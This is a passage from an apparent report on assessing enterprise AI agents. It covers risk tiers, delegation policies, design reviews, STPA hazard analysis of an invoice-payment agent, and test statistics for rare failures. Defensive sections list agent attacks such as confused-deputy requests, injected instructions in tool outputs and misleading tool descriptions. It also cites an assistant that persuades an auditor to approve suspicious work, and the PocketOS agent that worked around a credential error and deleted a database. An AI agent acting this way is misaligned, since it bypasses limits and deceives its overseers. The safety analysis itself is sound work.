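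In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket on how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, Dayos put about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, in a tier where the agent acts without an engineer and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

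Dayos reports lower licensing costs but no error rates, so the case shows that such a scheme is workable but not whether it is safe. The scheme's lowest tier is also questionable, because an engineer can reverse a password reset but not what an intruder did with the account in the meantime. Reviewers should ask whether the company can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

The invoice agent's actions could fall into three tiers:

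| Action | Worst credible consequence | Can the company undo it? | Tier | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and look up its purchase order | Misread amount reaches a later step | Yes, before payment | Low | Agent |
| Put an invoice on hold | Late payment | Mostly | Low | Agent |
| Email a supplier | Disclosure of another supplier's prices | No | Medium | Agent drafts, clerk sends |
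| Schedule a matched payment to an unchanged account, within a daily limit | Loss up to the limit | Only until the bank sends the money | Medium | Agent, within limits set in software |
| Schedule any other payment | Large loss | Seldom | High | Agent prepares, clerk approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Payments to a thief until someone notices | The record, but not the payments | High | Agent flags the request, clerk confirms with the supplier and makes the change |
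| Delete or merge supplier records | Missed payments, then stopped deliveries | Perhaps, from a backup | High | Clerk only |

A single tier for the whole agent would have to be high because the agent can change bank details, so the company would have to apply its strictest rules even to looking up a purchase order. Staff would probably then treat the rules as a formality or argue for a lower tier. Assigning a tier to each action avoids this and shows the company the easiest way to reduce risk, which here is to remove the agent's ability to edit bank details.

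The agent as a whole still needs a tier because its actions can combine. Reading an email is low-tier, but the email can influence a payment, and many small payments add up to a large one. The agent also needs a tier because its actions share a model, a memory and often a set of credentials. If its login can delete supplier records, a written rule against deletion does not reduce the damage a failure could do. The whole agent should therefore take the tier of the worst thing it could do with its actual access, whether through one action or several combined, and that tier should apply to the shared parts.

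### What stays with people

A tier states how serious an action is, but someone still has to decide who takes it. Arora and colleagues propose recording this in an Agentic Delegation Policy, which a team writes once it has justified using an agent. The policy has six parts:

- Purpose covers the goal, the criteria for success and the conditions under which the agent must stop.
- Authority covers what the agent may do and under how much oversight.
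- Information and memory covers which sources it may trust and what it may keep.
- Coordination covers when it must ask a question, hand over the work or call a person.
- Assurance covers monitoring, logs and attack scenarios for testing.
- Evolution covers versions, repeat tests, rollback and incident response.

Each action an agent might take is autonomous, advisory or prohibited. The agent may take autonomous actions without review. It may propose advisory actions, but a person must approve them before it takes them. It may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions.

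The main example is a hospital system in which a coordinating agent directs three others: one compares medication records, one deals with insurers and bookings, and one drafts instructions for the patient. The system may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists autonomously. It may flag discrepancies and draft discharge instructions for a clinician. It may not sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders. If two agents disagree, a clinician decides. The system must stop if chart data are still missing after two hours. When the episode of care ends, it deletes its notes on the patient and keeps only anonymised patterns.

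The stop conditions may be the most valuable part, because teams easily forget them. Arora and colleagues observe that "keep trying" is itself a decision about requirements. The PocketOS agent hit a credential error and kept looking for a way around it. A rule to stop and report credential errors would have addressed that failure, if something other than the model had enforced it.

The example also has a weakness. It lets the agent compare medication lists autonomously because the agent only reads them, but a clinician may rely on the comparison, and a missed drug interaction could injure the patient. Under the aviation approach, reviewers would grade the comparison by the severity of that injury. If reviewers sort actions only by whether they change a record, they will grade read-only actions too low when people rely on the output.

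No published evidence shows how the policy performs in use. Arora and colleagues developed it with two senior practitioners, one from enterprise systems and one from healthcare, and illustrated it with worked examples. They say the next step is to validate it on real systems. Its questions are good, and teams that answer them may build safer agents, but nobody has yet compared those teams with teams that don't use the policy.

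### Architecture

By this point the reviewers know which actions are dangerous and can ask for a design that separates them. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one with unrestricted access, but warns that multiple agents can misunderstand or conflict with one another. A reasonable compromise is to split a system into separate agents only where permissions differ.

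At the invoice company, the component that reads suppliers' emails should hold no credentials for payments or supplier records. It could output only a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a purchase-order number, for an ordinary program to compare with the company's records. A malicious invoice might still make the component output a wrong amount, which the comparison should usually catch. The invoice could not make it change a bank account, because the component lacks the credentials to do so.

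Bank of Singapore has built a similar system, in which agents extract information from customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. People check the documents at set points and make the final decision. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. IMDA presents this as a way to limit autonomy by design, and generally prefers limits imposed by ordinary software to instructions that a model might not follow.

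A design review should decide separately whether agents supplied inside other companies' products may work outside those products. MSD, a pharmaceutical company and another of IMDA's case studies, confines such agents to the product they came with by default. A supplier may have tested its agent thoroughly within its own product but not with MSD's other systems.

### What evidence to require

Low-tier actions may need only a short test and a named owner. For high-tier actions, reviewers should expect a hazard analysis, perhaps using STPA, test results and, where the stakes justify it, a safety case that ties the evidence together. They shouldn't count on suppliers for much of this evidence. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which 25 of 30 deployed agents had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

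Sure's CAGE-1 is an attempt to set out what an enterprise should ask for. It has 12 dimensions. Several concern control over individual actions, namely identity and authority, policy enforcement, tool safety, planning and human oversight. Two concern the trustworthiness of retrieved information and memory. The rest are audit, the handling of conflicts, behaviour on failure, operational readiness and business fitness. An evaluator scores each from 0 to 4:

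| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, uncontrolled | Nobody manages the behaviour, or its state is unknown |
| 1, manual | Control depends on people |
| 2, defined | Documents describe the control, but software does not apply it consistently |
| 3, enforced | Software enforces the control while the agent runs |
| 4, assured | Software enforces the control, and the company monitors it, keeps evidence and can replay decisions |

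An agent should score 3 or 4 on high-risk dimensions before it goes into production. A high score on usefulness can't compensate for a low one on authority.

Sure's central requirement, Prebind Assurance, is proof that an action met its conditions before it took effect. In his example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a known supplier $75,000. The person asking may create payment requests, but payments above $50,000 need a finance approver, even if the company has paid the supplier before. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must then hold it without sending anything to the bank and write a receipt recording who asked, which rule applied and why the payment stopped. Once the approver agrees, someone runs the same request again and it goes through.

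Reviewers could quite easily turn this into a test for the invoice agent. The replay is practical because it reruns an ordinary rule, which should give the same answer for the same request, and doesn't require the model to repeat its reasoning. The scoring is less convincing because a phone call to confirm new bank details is a manual control and would score 1 even if clerks always made it. It would reach 3 only if software blocked the change until a clerk recorded the call. Reviewers could fairly ask for that improvement, but the call itself would still provide most of the protection.

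In Sure's payment example, the tool safety score rises from 1 to 4 once the CAGE-1 controls are in place. He chose those scores for an invented scenario, so they illustrate the method but do not measure its effect. He suggests validating CAGE-1 on three to five agents, with deliberate faults such as stale data and missing approvals, but reports no such trial. CAGE-1 is the work of one independent author and, like the delegation policy, has not been tested in any published use.

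### Who attends and who can refuse

For the invoice agent, the meeting should include the head of accounts payable, the engineers building the agent, a security specialist, and the people responsible for the payment system and the supplier database. It should also include a clerk who handles invoices now, because the clerk will know, for instance, that one large supplier sends every invoice twice.

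IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided such roles for an agentic system that drafts reports. The use case owner is accountable for the system's responsible use, a technology risk team advises on access and controls, developers build and monitor the system, and users check its output. IMDA also advises companies in general to have senior executives decide which uses and what data access to permit.

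Everyone at the review needs the documents beforehand. Sure lists 12 documents, including a description of the agent, the tool register, a table of who may authorise what, the test scenarios and a record of the decision. That is reasonable for an agent that moves money but excessive for one that sorts mail. A page or two could cover the mail agent's purpose, access, owner and test results.

Sure's possible decisions are to approve, restrict, remediate, reject or continue monitoring, but he doesn't say who has the power to reject. The PwC example describes its risk team as advising. A company should specify who can reject an agent, because otherwise the review is only advisory. One workable rule is to let the owner of each connected system refuse access to it, and the security lead refuse release of anything in the high tier. A senior executive may overrule either, but must do so in writing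 and be named as accepting the remaining risk. None of these people should be responsible for meeting the launch date. DO-178C similarly requires someone other than the author to check the most critical work.

The consultancy Bain argues that legal, risk and compliance staff should solve problems instead of vetoing projects. It reports that the companies advancing fastest put a risk specialist in each priority team and involve the central risk function early. Early involvement should make refusals rarer and waste less work when they happen. Companies still need someone who can refuse, particularly since a specialist who has spent months with a team may find it hard to tell them no.

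### Conditions for release and repeat review

An approval should name exactly what is approved, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and limits. It should also state what the company must have ready on the first day, such as a working way to stop the agent and a person on call. If any of the named parts changes, the approval no longer describes the system in use. In the HSE study, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the 34 incidents.

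A small correction to the agent's instructions might need only a repeat of the tests, but a new tool, wider permissions, a higher payment limit or a new source of outside text should go back to the reviewers. For a new model, Arora and colleagues want tests of accuracy, the boundaries between levels of authority and the conditions for calling a person. In the hospital example, they also require clinical sign-off. These checks make sense because a more accurate model could still be worse at stopping when it should.

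An agent's tier can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the invoice company reassigns the clerks who used to process payments by hand. An outage that once gave them a busy afternoon could now stop payments for a week. IMDA's risk factors include the number and importance of the processes an agent supports, and both tend to grow without anyone formally deciding that they should. An expiry date on each approval, perhaps after a year for high-tier agents, would force someone to review it. An incident should bring that date forward.

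### Review at the scale of hundreds of agents

Bain's strongest criticism of the review process is that intake assessments, governance forums and requests to architecture review boards, though helpful, don't scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. Bain would put the controls in the software platform that runs the agents, where rules apply to every agent every time without relying on somebody remembering to check a policy document.

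The objection is right that no committee can examine thousands of actions a day, and a design review should never try. It should set limits, such as the maximum payment or the list of forbidden tools, which software then enforces on each action. Bain's platform also depends on some kind of review, because somebody has to decide the rules.

The number of agents is a more serious problem. If six people spend two hours on each of 300 agents, the meetings alone take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's working time. If all the agents use the same supplier's model, an update could send them all back for review at once. If only 30 of the agents are high-tier, full meetings for those take 360 hours, which a large company could manage, but the other 270 need a faster route.

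MSD, which has 75,000 employees, already matches its procedures to an agent's level of agency. It assigns each agent to one of five levels, taking account of its permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light procedure, those at the middle levels an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels an architecture review and testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software to enforce policies while agents run, and wants it in place before enabling the higher levels.

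For low tiers, a company can approve a pattern once and let teams reuse it. One pattern might cover agents that answer employees' questions from a single internal document collection and have no other tools. IMDA similarly suggests that security teams define secure templates for product teams to implement or adapt. Teams that stay within the pattern only need to register their agent and run the standard tests before going ahead. Adding anything more, even one tool that writes data, requires a review.

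Teams will have an incentive to describe their agents as low-tier. The platform can remove much of that incentive by granting each agent only the permissions that belong to its approved pattern, so an agent whose role has been understated can't do its job. A mistake in an approved pattern reaches every agent built from it, so the patterns should be reviewed more strictly than any single low-tier agent.

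## How can hazards be found before deployment?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause a loss. A team can do one on paper, while it is still easy to change what an agent may do. One established method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the parts of a system and work out what happens when each one fails. Another is STPA, in which they start by listing the losses, then look for ways people and software could lose control of the system. Security specialists also use threat modelling to find what someone could deliberately make the system do.

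### Failure mode and effects analysis

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe FMEA as a process that works upwards from the components with the help of a table. Analysts record how each component might fail, why, and what would follow. They score the severity, the likelihood and the difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. One row for the accounts-payable agent, with invented scores, might look like this:

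| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Language model that reads invoices |
| Failure mode | Copies an invoice number wrongly |
| Cause | Blurred scan |
| Effect | The duplicate check does not recognise a second copy, and the company pays twice |
| Severity | 6 |
| Likelihood | 4 |
| Difficulty of detection | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 |
| Action | Also compare supplier, amount and date |

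An engineer could fill in dozens of such rows in a day, and many would be useful. The risk priority number is less useful. A failure that could bankrupt the company might score 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for detection. These multiply to 160, which would rank the failure below an occasional double payment.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to cover failures that originate in data, models, tools, people, attackers and governance. For agents, it adds failures in planning and action. Its list includes problems that a software team might overlook, such as a tool whose interface has changed or staff who don't know whom to tell about an error.

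Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, applied severity classes from FMEA to a system that, much like the invoice agent, looks for bills a company owes but has not entered in its accounts. They classified problems found while the system ran, so this was not an analysis before deployment. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, their software classed 10,210 findings as marginal and 243 as critical, leaving about 2% for people to investigate. But it could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's stages hid the difference. Most of the team work for Reins AI, and they tested a single early system with known defects, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The result suggests that a team should examine how an agent's parts fit together before measuring how well each one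 performs.

FMEA works less well for losses that occur even though nothing has failed. Suppose a supplier has delivered goods worth €4,000, but the warehouse has not yet recorded the delivery. The agent correctly puts the invoice on hold. The supplier complains, so a clerk phones the warehouse, confirms the delivery and pays by hand on the bank's website, as company rules allow. The accounting ledger imports manual payments only overnight. That afternoon the warehouse records the delivery. The agent now finds a valid invoice that the ledger lists as unpaid, so it schedules the payment and the company pays twice.

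The agent, the clerk, the warehouse and the ledger all worked as intended. An analyst using FMEA might still list "pays twice" as a failure of the agent, but would tend to look for the cause inside the agent. The extra comparison in the last row of the table would not help, because the ledger does not yet contain the first payment.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) has a similar limitation. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a structured examination of a planned or existing process for problems that could endanger people or equipment, or prevent efficient operation. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than" to each step. For the step "pay the supplier", these would prompt questions about a missing payment, an overpayment and a payment to somebody else. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches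 to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for a study of coding agents because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and against FMEA because it concentrates on individual components. Both methods could still work well for the ordinary software around the invoice company's model, where the steps are fixed.

### STPA on the same agent

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA from a theory that attributes accidents to inadequate control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to the process below it and receives feedback about the results. It chooses those commands using its process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. The agent that paid twice had a wrong process model because the ledger it used as feedback was several hours out of date.

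The method began with physical systems but also suits pure software. Google's reliability engineers describe adopting the theory behind it for their own services in an article for the computing association USENIX. The technology site besthub.dev gives an example from Google in 2021, in which a program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its allowance. The program could follow this rule and still cut a quota below what the service needed, which would leave the service short of capacity.

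In the four steps of an STPA, analysts define losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to them. In this example, the invoice company has already adopted the restrictions from its design review. The agent may schedule matched payments within a daily limit, a clerk must approve all other payments, and only clerks may change bank details.

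The company might decide that it cannot accept three losses:

- L1: it pays money that it does not owe, or pays the wrong person.
- L2: a supplier stops deliveries because of unpaid invoices.
- L3: an outsider learns confidential prices or bank details.

It then identifies hazards, the states that could lead to those losses in bad circumstances:

- H1: a scheduled payment would go to an account that the supplier does not control (L1, L2).
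- H2: a scheduled payment is for something the company does not owe (L1).
- H3: a valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date (L2).
- H4: a message to one supplier contains another supplier's information (L3).

The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. H2, for example, becomes "the company must not schedule a payment it does not owe". This is still too general to implement, but the analysts can refer back to it in later steps.

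Analysts usually draw the control structure as a diagram. It can also fit in a table:

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Sets the daily limit and the number of clerks | Weekly count of late payments; complaints about wrong payments, often months later |
| Clerk | Approves or rejects payments, changes bank details, stops the agent | The invoice, the agent's summary, phone calls with suppliers |
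| Agent | Schedules payments, places and lifts holds, updates suppliers' contact details | Emails, purchase orders, delivery records, the ledger |
| Payment program | Sends payments to the bank, refuses those over the limit | Confirmations from the bank |

The table already shows that the finance director learns about late payments within a week but about wrong payments only after months, which is a weakness.

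Next, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could create a hazard. Someone might not give it, give it when it is wrong, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it too long. Four of the commands produce these results:

| Command | Not given | Wrongly given | Mistimed or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
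| Agent schedules a payment | A valid invoice passes its due date (H3) | Agent pays an invoice that a clerk has already paid (H2) | Agent pays before the goods arrive (H2) | Not applicable to a single payment |
| Agent places a hold | Agent pays an invoice that the company disputes (H2) | Agent holds a valid invoice from an essential supplier (H3) | Hold arrives after the money has left (H2) | Agent lifts the hold before a clerk has settled the dispute (H2) |
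| Clerk stops the agent | Agent continues after wrong payments come to light (H1, H2) | Clerk stops a healthy agent on a busy day, with nobody to replace it (H3) | Clerk stops the agent after the day's payments have gone (H1, H2) | Clerk restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the cause (H1, H2) |
| Director raises the daily limit | Valid invoices wait in a queue (H3) | Director raises the limit without knowing how often the agent errs (H2) | Director raises the limit before new checks are working (H2) | A temporary increase stays in force (H2) |

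The analysts wait until later to consider how likely each entry is and whether a safeguard already exists, so that they don't dismiss an entry because someone believes a safeguard covers it. The table also records the dangers of being too cautious. For example, the clerk's stop command can create a hazard when nobody is available to do the agent's work.

In the last step, the analysts look for reasons why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would have no effect. They then write requirements to prevent those scenarios:

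| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays an invoice that a clerk has already paid | The ledger does not show manual payments until the next day | The payment program must check the bank's list of same-day payments before it releases a payment |
| Agent lifts a hold before a clerk has settled the dispute | The supplier writes that the matter is resolved, and the agent accepts this | Only a clerk can lift a hold that results from a dispute |
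| Clerk stops the agent too late | The clerk needs a manager's permission, and the manager is in a meeting | Any clerk may stop the agent at once, and stopping it must also withhold payments not yet sent |

None of these requirements depends on the model behaving better. A conventional controller stores its process model in program variables, which engineers can inspect. With an agent, they can recover the text it received but can't reliably tell what the model concluded from it. So it is usually safer to enforce the requirement in the payment program, which can check the bank's records directly.

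### A hazard that management creates

The analysis should cover the finance director's commands as well as the agent's. For example, a new contract might double the number of invoices in December. Payments over the daily limit of €50,000 would wait for a clerk, the queue would grow, and suppliers would begin to charge late fees. The director, whose bonus depends partly on paying suppliers on time, might then raise the limit to €200,000 for one month.

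Late payments fall, so the change looks like a success in the weekly report. The company moves two clerks to other work. Nobody is assigned to lower the limit again, so it stays raised in January. In March, a software update makes the agent match some invoices to the wrong purchase orders, and it pays out €200,000 in a day before a clerk notices.

The payment program enforced the limit correctly throughout, so an FMEA of it would have revealed no fault. The hazard had existed since December, when the director, without any evidence about the agent's errors, raised the amount it could lose in a day. A hazardous state can last a long time before an accident, which gives engineers time to intervene (besthub.dev), and in this case the company had two months to restore the lower limit.

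The payment program should be required to return to the old limit after 30 days unless someone who is not responsible for paying invoices on time renews the increase. To correct the imbalance in the feedback, the director should also receive a weekly estimate of wrong payments, based on a sample that a clerk checks by hand, alongside the count of late payments.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in what AI developers publish about controlling their own coding agents. The documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. They describe restrictions such as lists of permitted commands, but not who updates those lists. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may well have assigned these jobs internally.

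### Applications to AI agents

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tested the method on a hypothetical AI research assistant that has access to an AI company's confidential code and whose trustworthiness is unknown. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same scenario, so Mylius could compare his results with theirs. He listed six possible losses and 18 hazards but analyzed only one loss and one hazard in detail, the transfer of sensitive data to outsiders. He then picked four of the resulting unsafe control actions as illustrations and developed a loss scenario for each.

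In one scenario, staff detect a leak but delay shutting the assistant down because they are under pressure to finish important research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a command to reset the assistant's memory fails because of a software bug, and no one checks whether it worked. In a third, the assistant persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. Mylius reports that STPA made several such causes explicit, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. Some are organisational or human causes that tests of the model alone would be unlikely to find.

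The comparison is weak evidence that STPA works better than less structured analysis. The original safety case was a sketch and wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful second look would have added something. One person carried out the STPA, and he did not count how many of his findings were new. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A fair test would give two teams the same agent and amount of time.

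Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic coding agent inside an AI company. Using STPA, they identified eight hazards, one of which was that safeguards might not match the current model's abilities. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent too late because its procedures are slow or the warning arrives late. Another of the methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variations in work combine. With it they identified four ways a well-designed system could deteriorate. In one, several safeguards gradually loosen at once under the same pressure to work faster. This would happen at the invoice company if it raised the payment limit, reassigned clerks and shortened the checks on new suppliers in the same quarter, each for a good reason. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and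 did not confirm that any of these plausible hazards occur in practice.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to office work, in which an agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools that list events, change events and send emails. The user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other participants, but it tells them about the medical appointment, even though all three tools work correctly and nobody has attacked the agent.

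Doshi and colleagues use a simplified STPA to find hazards. They list the people affected, what each of them values, and the losses that would result if the agent disregarded those values. They turn the resulting requirements into rules about which data may flow into each tool and the order of tool calls. In a formal model of the agent, a checking program quickly found leaks without the rules. With them, it found none among the sequences it examined, and the modeled agent could still reschedule meetings. This is promising, but the rules depend on correct labels for private data and have not yet been tried on a running agent.

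Language models can also draft the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, which the model must fill or explain why it doesn't apply. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots keep the model from skipping a combination by accident, but the model also writes the list of controllers, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots. A longer list isn't necessarily better either, because a clerk or engineer has to read every entry. Tetteh and colleagues warn that models can cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test, so their tool checks for both.

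### Adding an adversary

All the scenarios at the invoice company so far could happen without an attacker. In threat modelling, security specialists assume that someone is trying to break in, and they consider who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and which parts the attacker can reach. An attacker can deliberately cause a rare combination of events, which makes the likelihood column of an FMEA unreliable.

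The invoice company has a rule that clerks must phone a supplier before changing its bank details. The agent can't change bank details, but it can update contact details, which seemed harmless. A thief sends an email in the supplier's name with a new phone number, which the agent records. Three weeks later, the thief asks for payments to go to a new account. The agent correctly passes this request to a clerk, who phones the number on file and speaks to the thief.

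An honest mistake would rarely produce both steps in that order. The remedy is fairly simple once a team has found the attack. Clerks should use a telephone number from the signed contract, or one that has not changed for several months, and the company should treat changes to telephone numbers as strictly as changes to bank accounts. After the threat model, the team therefore needs to correct the design review's criticality tiers, which covered payments and bank details but not telephone numbers.

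ASD's ACSC and its partners call a related pattern the "confused deputy". Someone with few permissions gets an agent with many permissions to act for them. A supplier cannot schedule a payment, but it can write to an agent that can. The agencies describe other attacks that a team could apply to the control structure one link at a time:

- A thief who steals the agent's credentials could schedule payments in its name.
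- A compromised purchase-order tool could include instructions to the model in its answers.
- A misleading description could induce the agent to choose a malicious tool over a safe one.
- Thousands of fake invoices could use up the agent's capacity, so that genuine ones go unpaid.

A team that thought only about theft would probably miss the last attack, because it steals nothing. In the STPA, that attack leads to H3, an unpaid valid invoice.

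Published lists of common risks can help a team that has no security specialist. The agencies' further reading includes the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP). The agencies warn that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI concentrate on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. A team can check each entry in the agent list against every link in its diagram. This is only a start, because a general list can't include details specific to the company, such as the fact that its clerks phone the number on file.

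The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, the security extension of STPA. Analysts keep the losses, hazards and control structure, but add scenarios in which someone deliberately causes an unsafe control action. Sharing one model of the system saves the safety and security teams work and helps them notice when their requirements conflict. For example, a security team may want to lock the agent's account after any suspicious login, while the STPA shows that a sudden stop at the end of the month would leave suppliers unpaid. The company might then lock the account but have clerks ready to take over.

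### How far to trust the results

The results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements visible but do not remove them. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) reports the same problem with the control structure diagram, on which all later steps depend. The paper found that explicit steps for drawing it helped, but did not test whether separate teams would reach the same results.

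Replacing people with models does not solve this. When Tetteh and colleagues used their tool to analyse its own design, a pair of strong models found all eight governance principles the researchers were looking for, while a weaker pair found three. Agreement between analyses is also difficult to measure. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the analyses used different names for the same controllers.

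The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how much the diagram matters. A team that did not know about the stray access token would have drawn no link to the live system, so its analysis would probably have missed the deletion. Railway, the hosting company, would have had a better chance of catching it, because its engineers knew that a program could send the delete command and could have asked what would happen if the command was a mistake. This is easier to see in hindsight, but it is a reason to finish the design review's inventory of credentials before drawing the diagram.

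Agents with open-ended tasks are harder to analyse than the invoice agent. *ARGOS* (2026), which concerns robots, argues that analysts can't list a machine's functions in advance if users can ask it for anything. Doshi and colleagues think it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents, so they prefer agents with narrow tasks. An agent with ten tools can make 1,000 different sequences of three calls. STPA reduces this to 40 questions, four for each tool, but analysts still have to imagine the circumstances that would make each call dangerous.

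When an agent controls a web browser, its only command is something like "click", so analysts can learn more by defining commands by their effects, such as paying, deleting or sending information outside the company. They can then set requirements for each effect, regardless of which clicks produce it. This works only for effects they have thought of, and only if other software can recognise the effect and block it. If no software can do that, the company should narrow the agent's access before continuing the analysis.

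Experiments comparing the methods are rare and predate AI agents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Groups of students used STPA, FMEA or fault tree analysis, in which analysts work backwards from an accident to the events that could combine to cause it.

| Method | Average share of all reported safety requirements | Average time in minutes |
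|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 |

The STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but worked about 23% longer, so they reported only around 10% more per minute. The percentages are shares of what the students wrote down, so they do not measure how many of the real hazards any group found. Professionals might perform differently, since few of the students knew any of the methods beforehand.

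The most encouraging evidence from practice comes from Google. Mylius cites a pilot there in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They judged that finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Klein (2025), a Google engineer, claims in the abstract of his conference talk *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that his team has prevented major incidents by using STPA during design, but he gives no figures. Both accounts come from people who use the method and believe in it, and nobody can observe an incident that did not happen. Google has also had the resources to develop its own STPA training, and it says it needs more trained experts to use the method widely.

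None of the studies of AI agents described here measured whether an analysis led to fewer incidents. The main reasons to do one are its low cost and the specific hazards it reveals. Analyzing a small control structure like the invoice agent's might take two or three people a few days, which costs little compared with a day of wrong payments at the raised limit. For an agent that only sorts mail, a short FMEA and a check of its permissions would probably be enough.

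Companies could produce better evidence themselves with little extra work. Before release, the invoice company could save a dated copy of its list of unsafe control actions. After each incident or near miss, someone would check whether the list had included it and, if not, whether the analysts had left out a controller or a link, or answered a question wrongly. After a year, the company would know what proportion of its incidents and near misses the analysis had predicted.

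## Can testing show that an agent is reliable enough?

A hazard analysis identifies the failures a company should worry about, and testing works well for estimating how often the fairly common ones happen. The invoice company could establish in just over a week whether its agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand. Testing for a rate below one in 100,000 would take more than two years, by which time the supplier would probably have replaced the model. For rare failures, a company therefore has to combine test results with limits that don't depend on the model.

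### The arithmetic of rare failures

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent takes ten steps to handle an invoice and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets all ten right about 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990). At 500 invoices a day, it would make a mistake on about five. At the same error rate, a 100-step task would succeed only about 90% of the time.

Multiplying the figures for single steps assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is rarely quite true. An agent that misreads an amount may carry the error through every later step, or a later comparison with the purchase order may catch it. Many mistakes also never lead to a wrong payment. It is therefore safer to measure results for whole invoices.

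Suppose the company tests *n* invoices and finds no wrong payment. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean invoices needed | Working days at 500 a day |
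|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 |

An agent has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were one in 1,000, it would process 3,000 invoices without a wrong payment only 5% of the time. An agent ten times better would pass about 74% of the time. One wrong payment also makes the test longer, because the bound then rises to about 4.7/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 after a single failure, the company would need about 474,000 invoices, or nearly 950 working days. That target is reasonable for a company that handles 125,000 invoices a year, since it still allows about one wrong payment a year.

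The company could save time by running the agent on archived invoices. It would need 300,000 different ones, which is 2.4 years of its archive, and the right answer for each. Running 3,000 invoices 100 times each would also produce 300,000 results, but these would mostly measure how much the agent's answers vary on the same invoice, and would be a poor guide to how it handles invoices unlike those 3,000. The archive also lacks any types of fraud invented since, and it may include wrong payments that nobody noticed, which the test would count as correct.

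NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about software that lives depend on, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US aviation regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

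Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but this still requires far too much testing. They can also have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, which engineers can't test at such low failure rates either.

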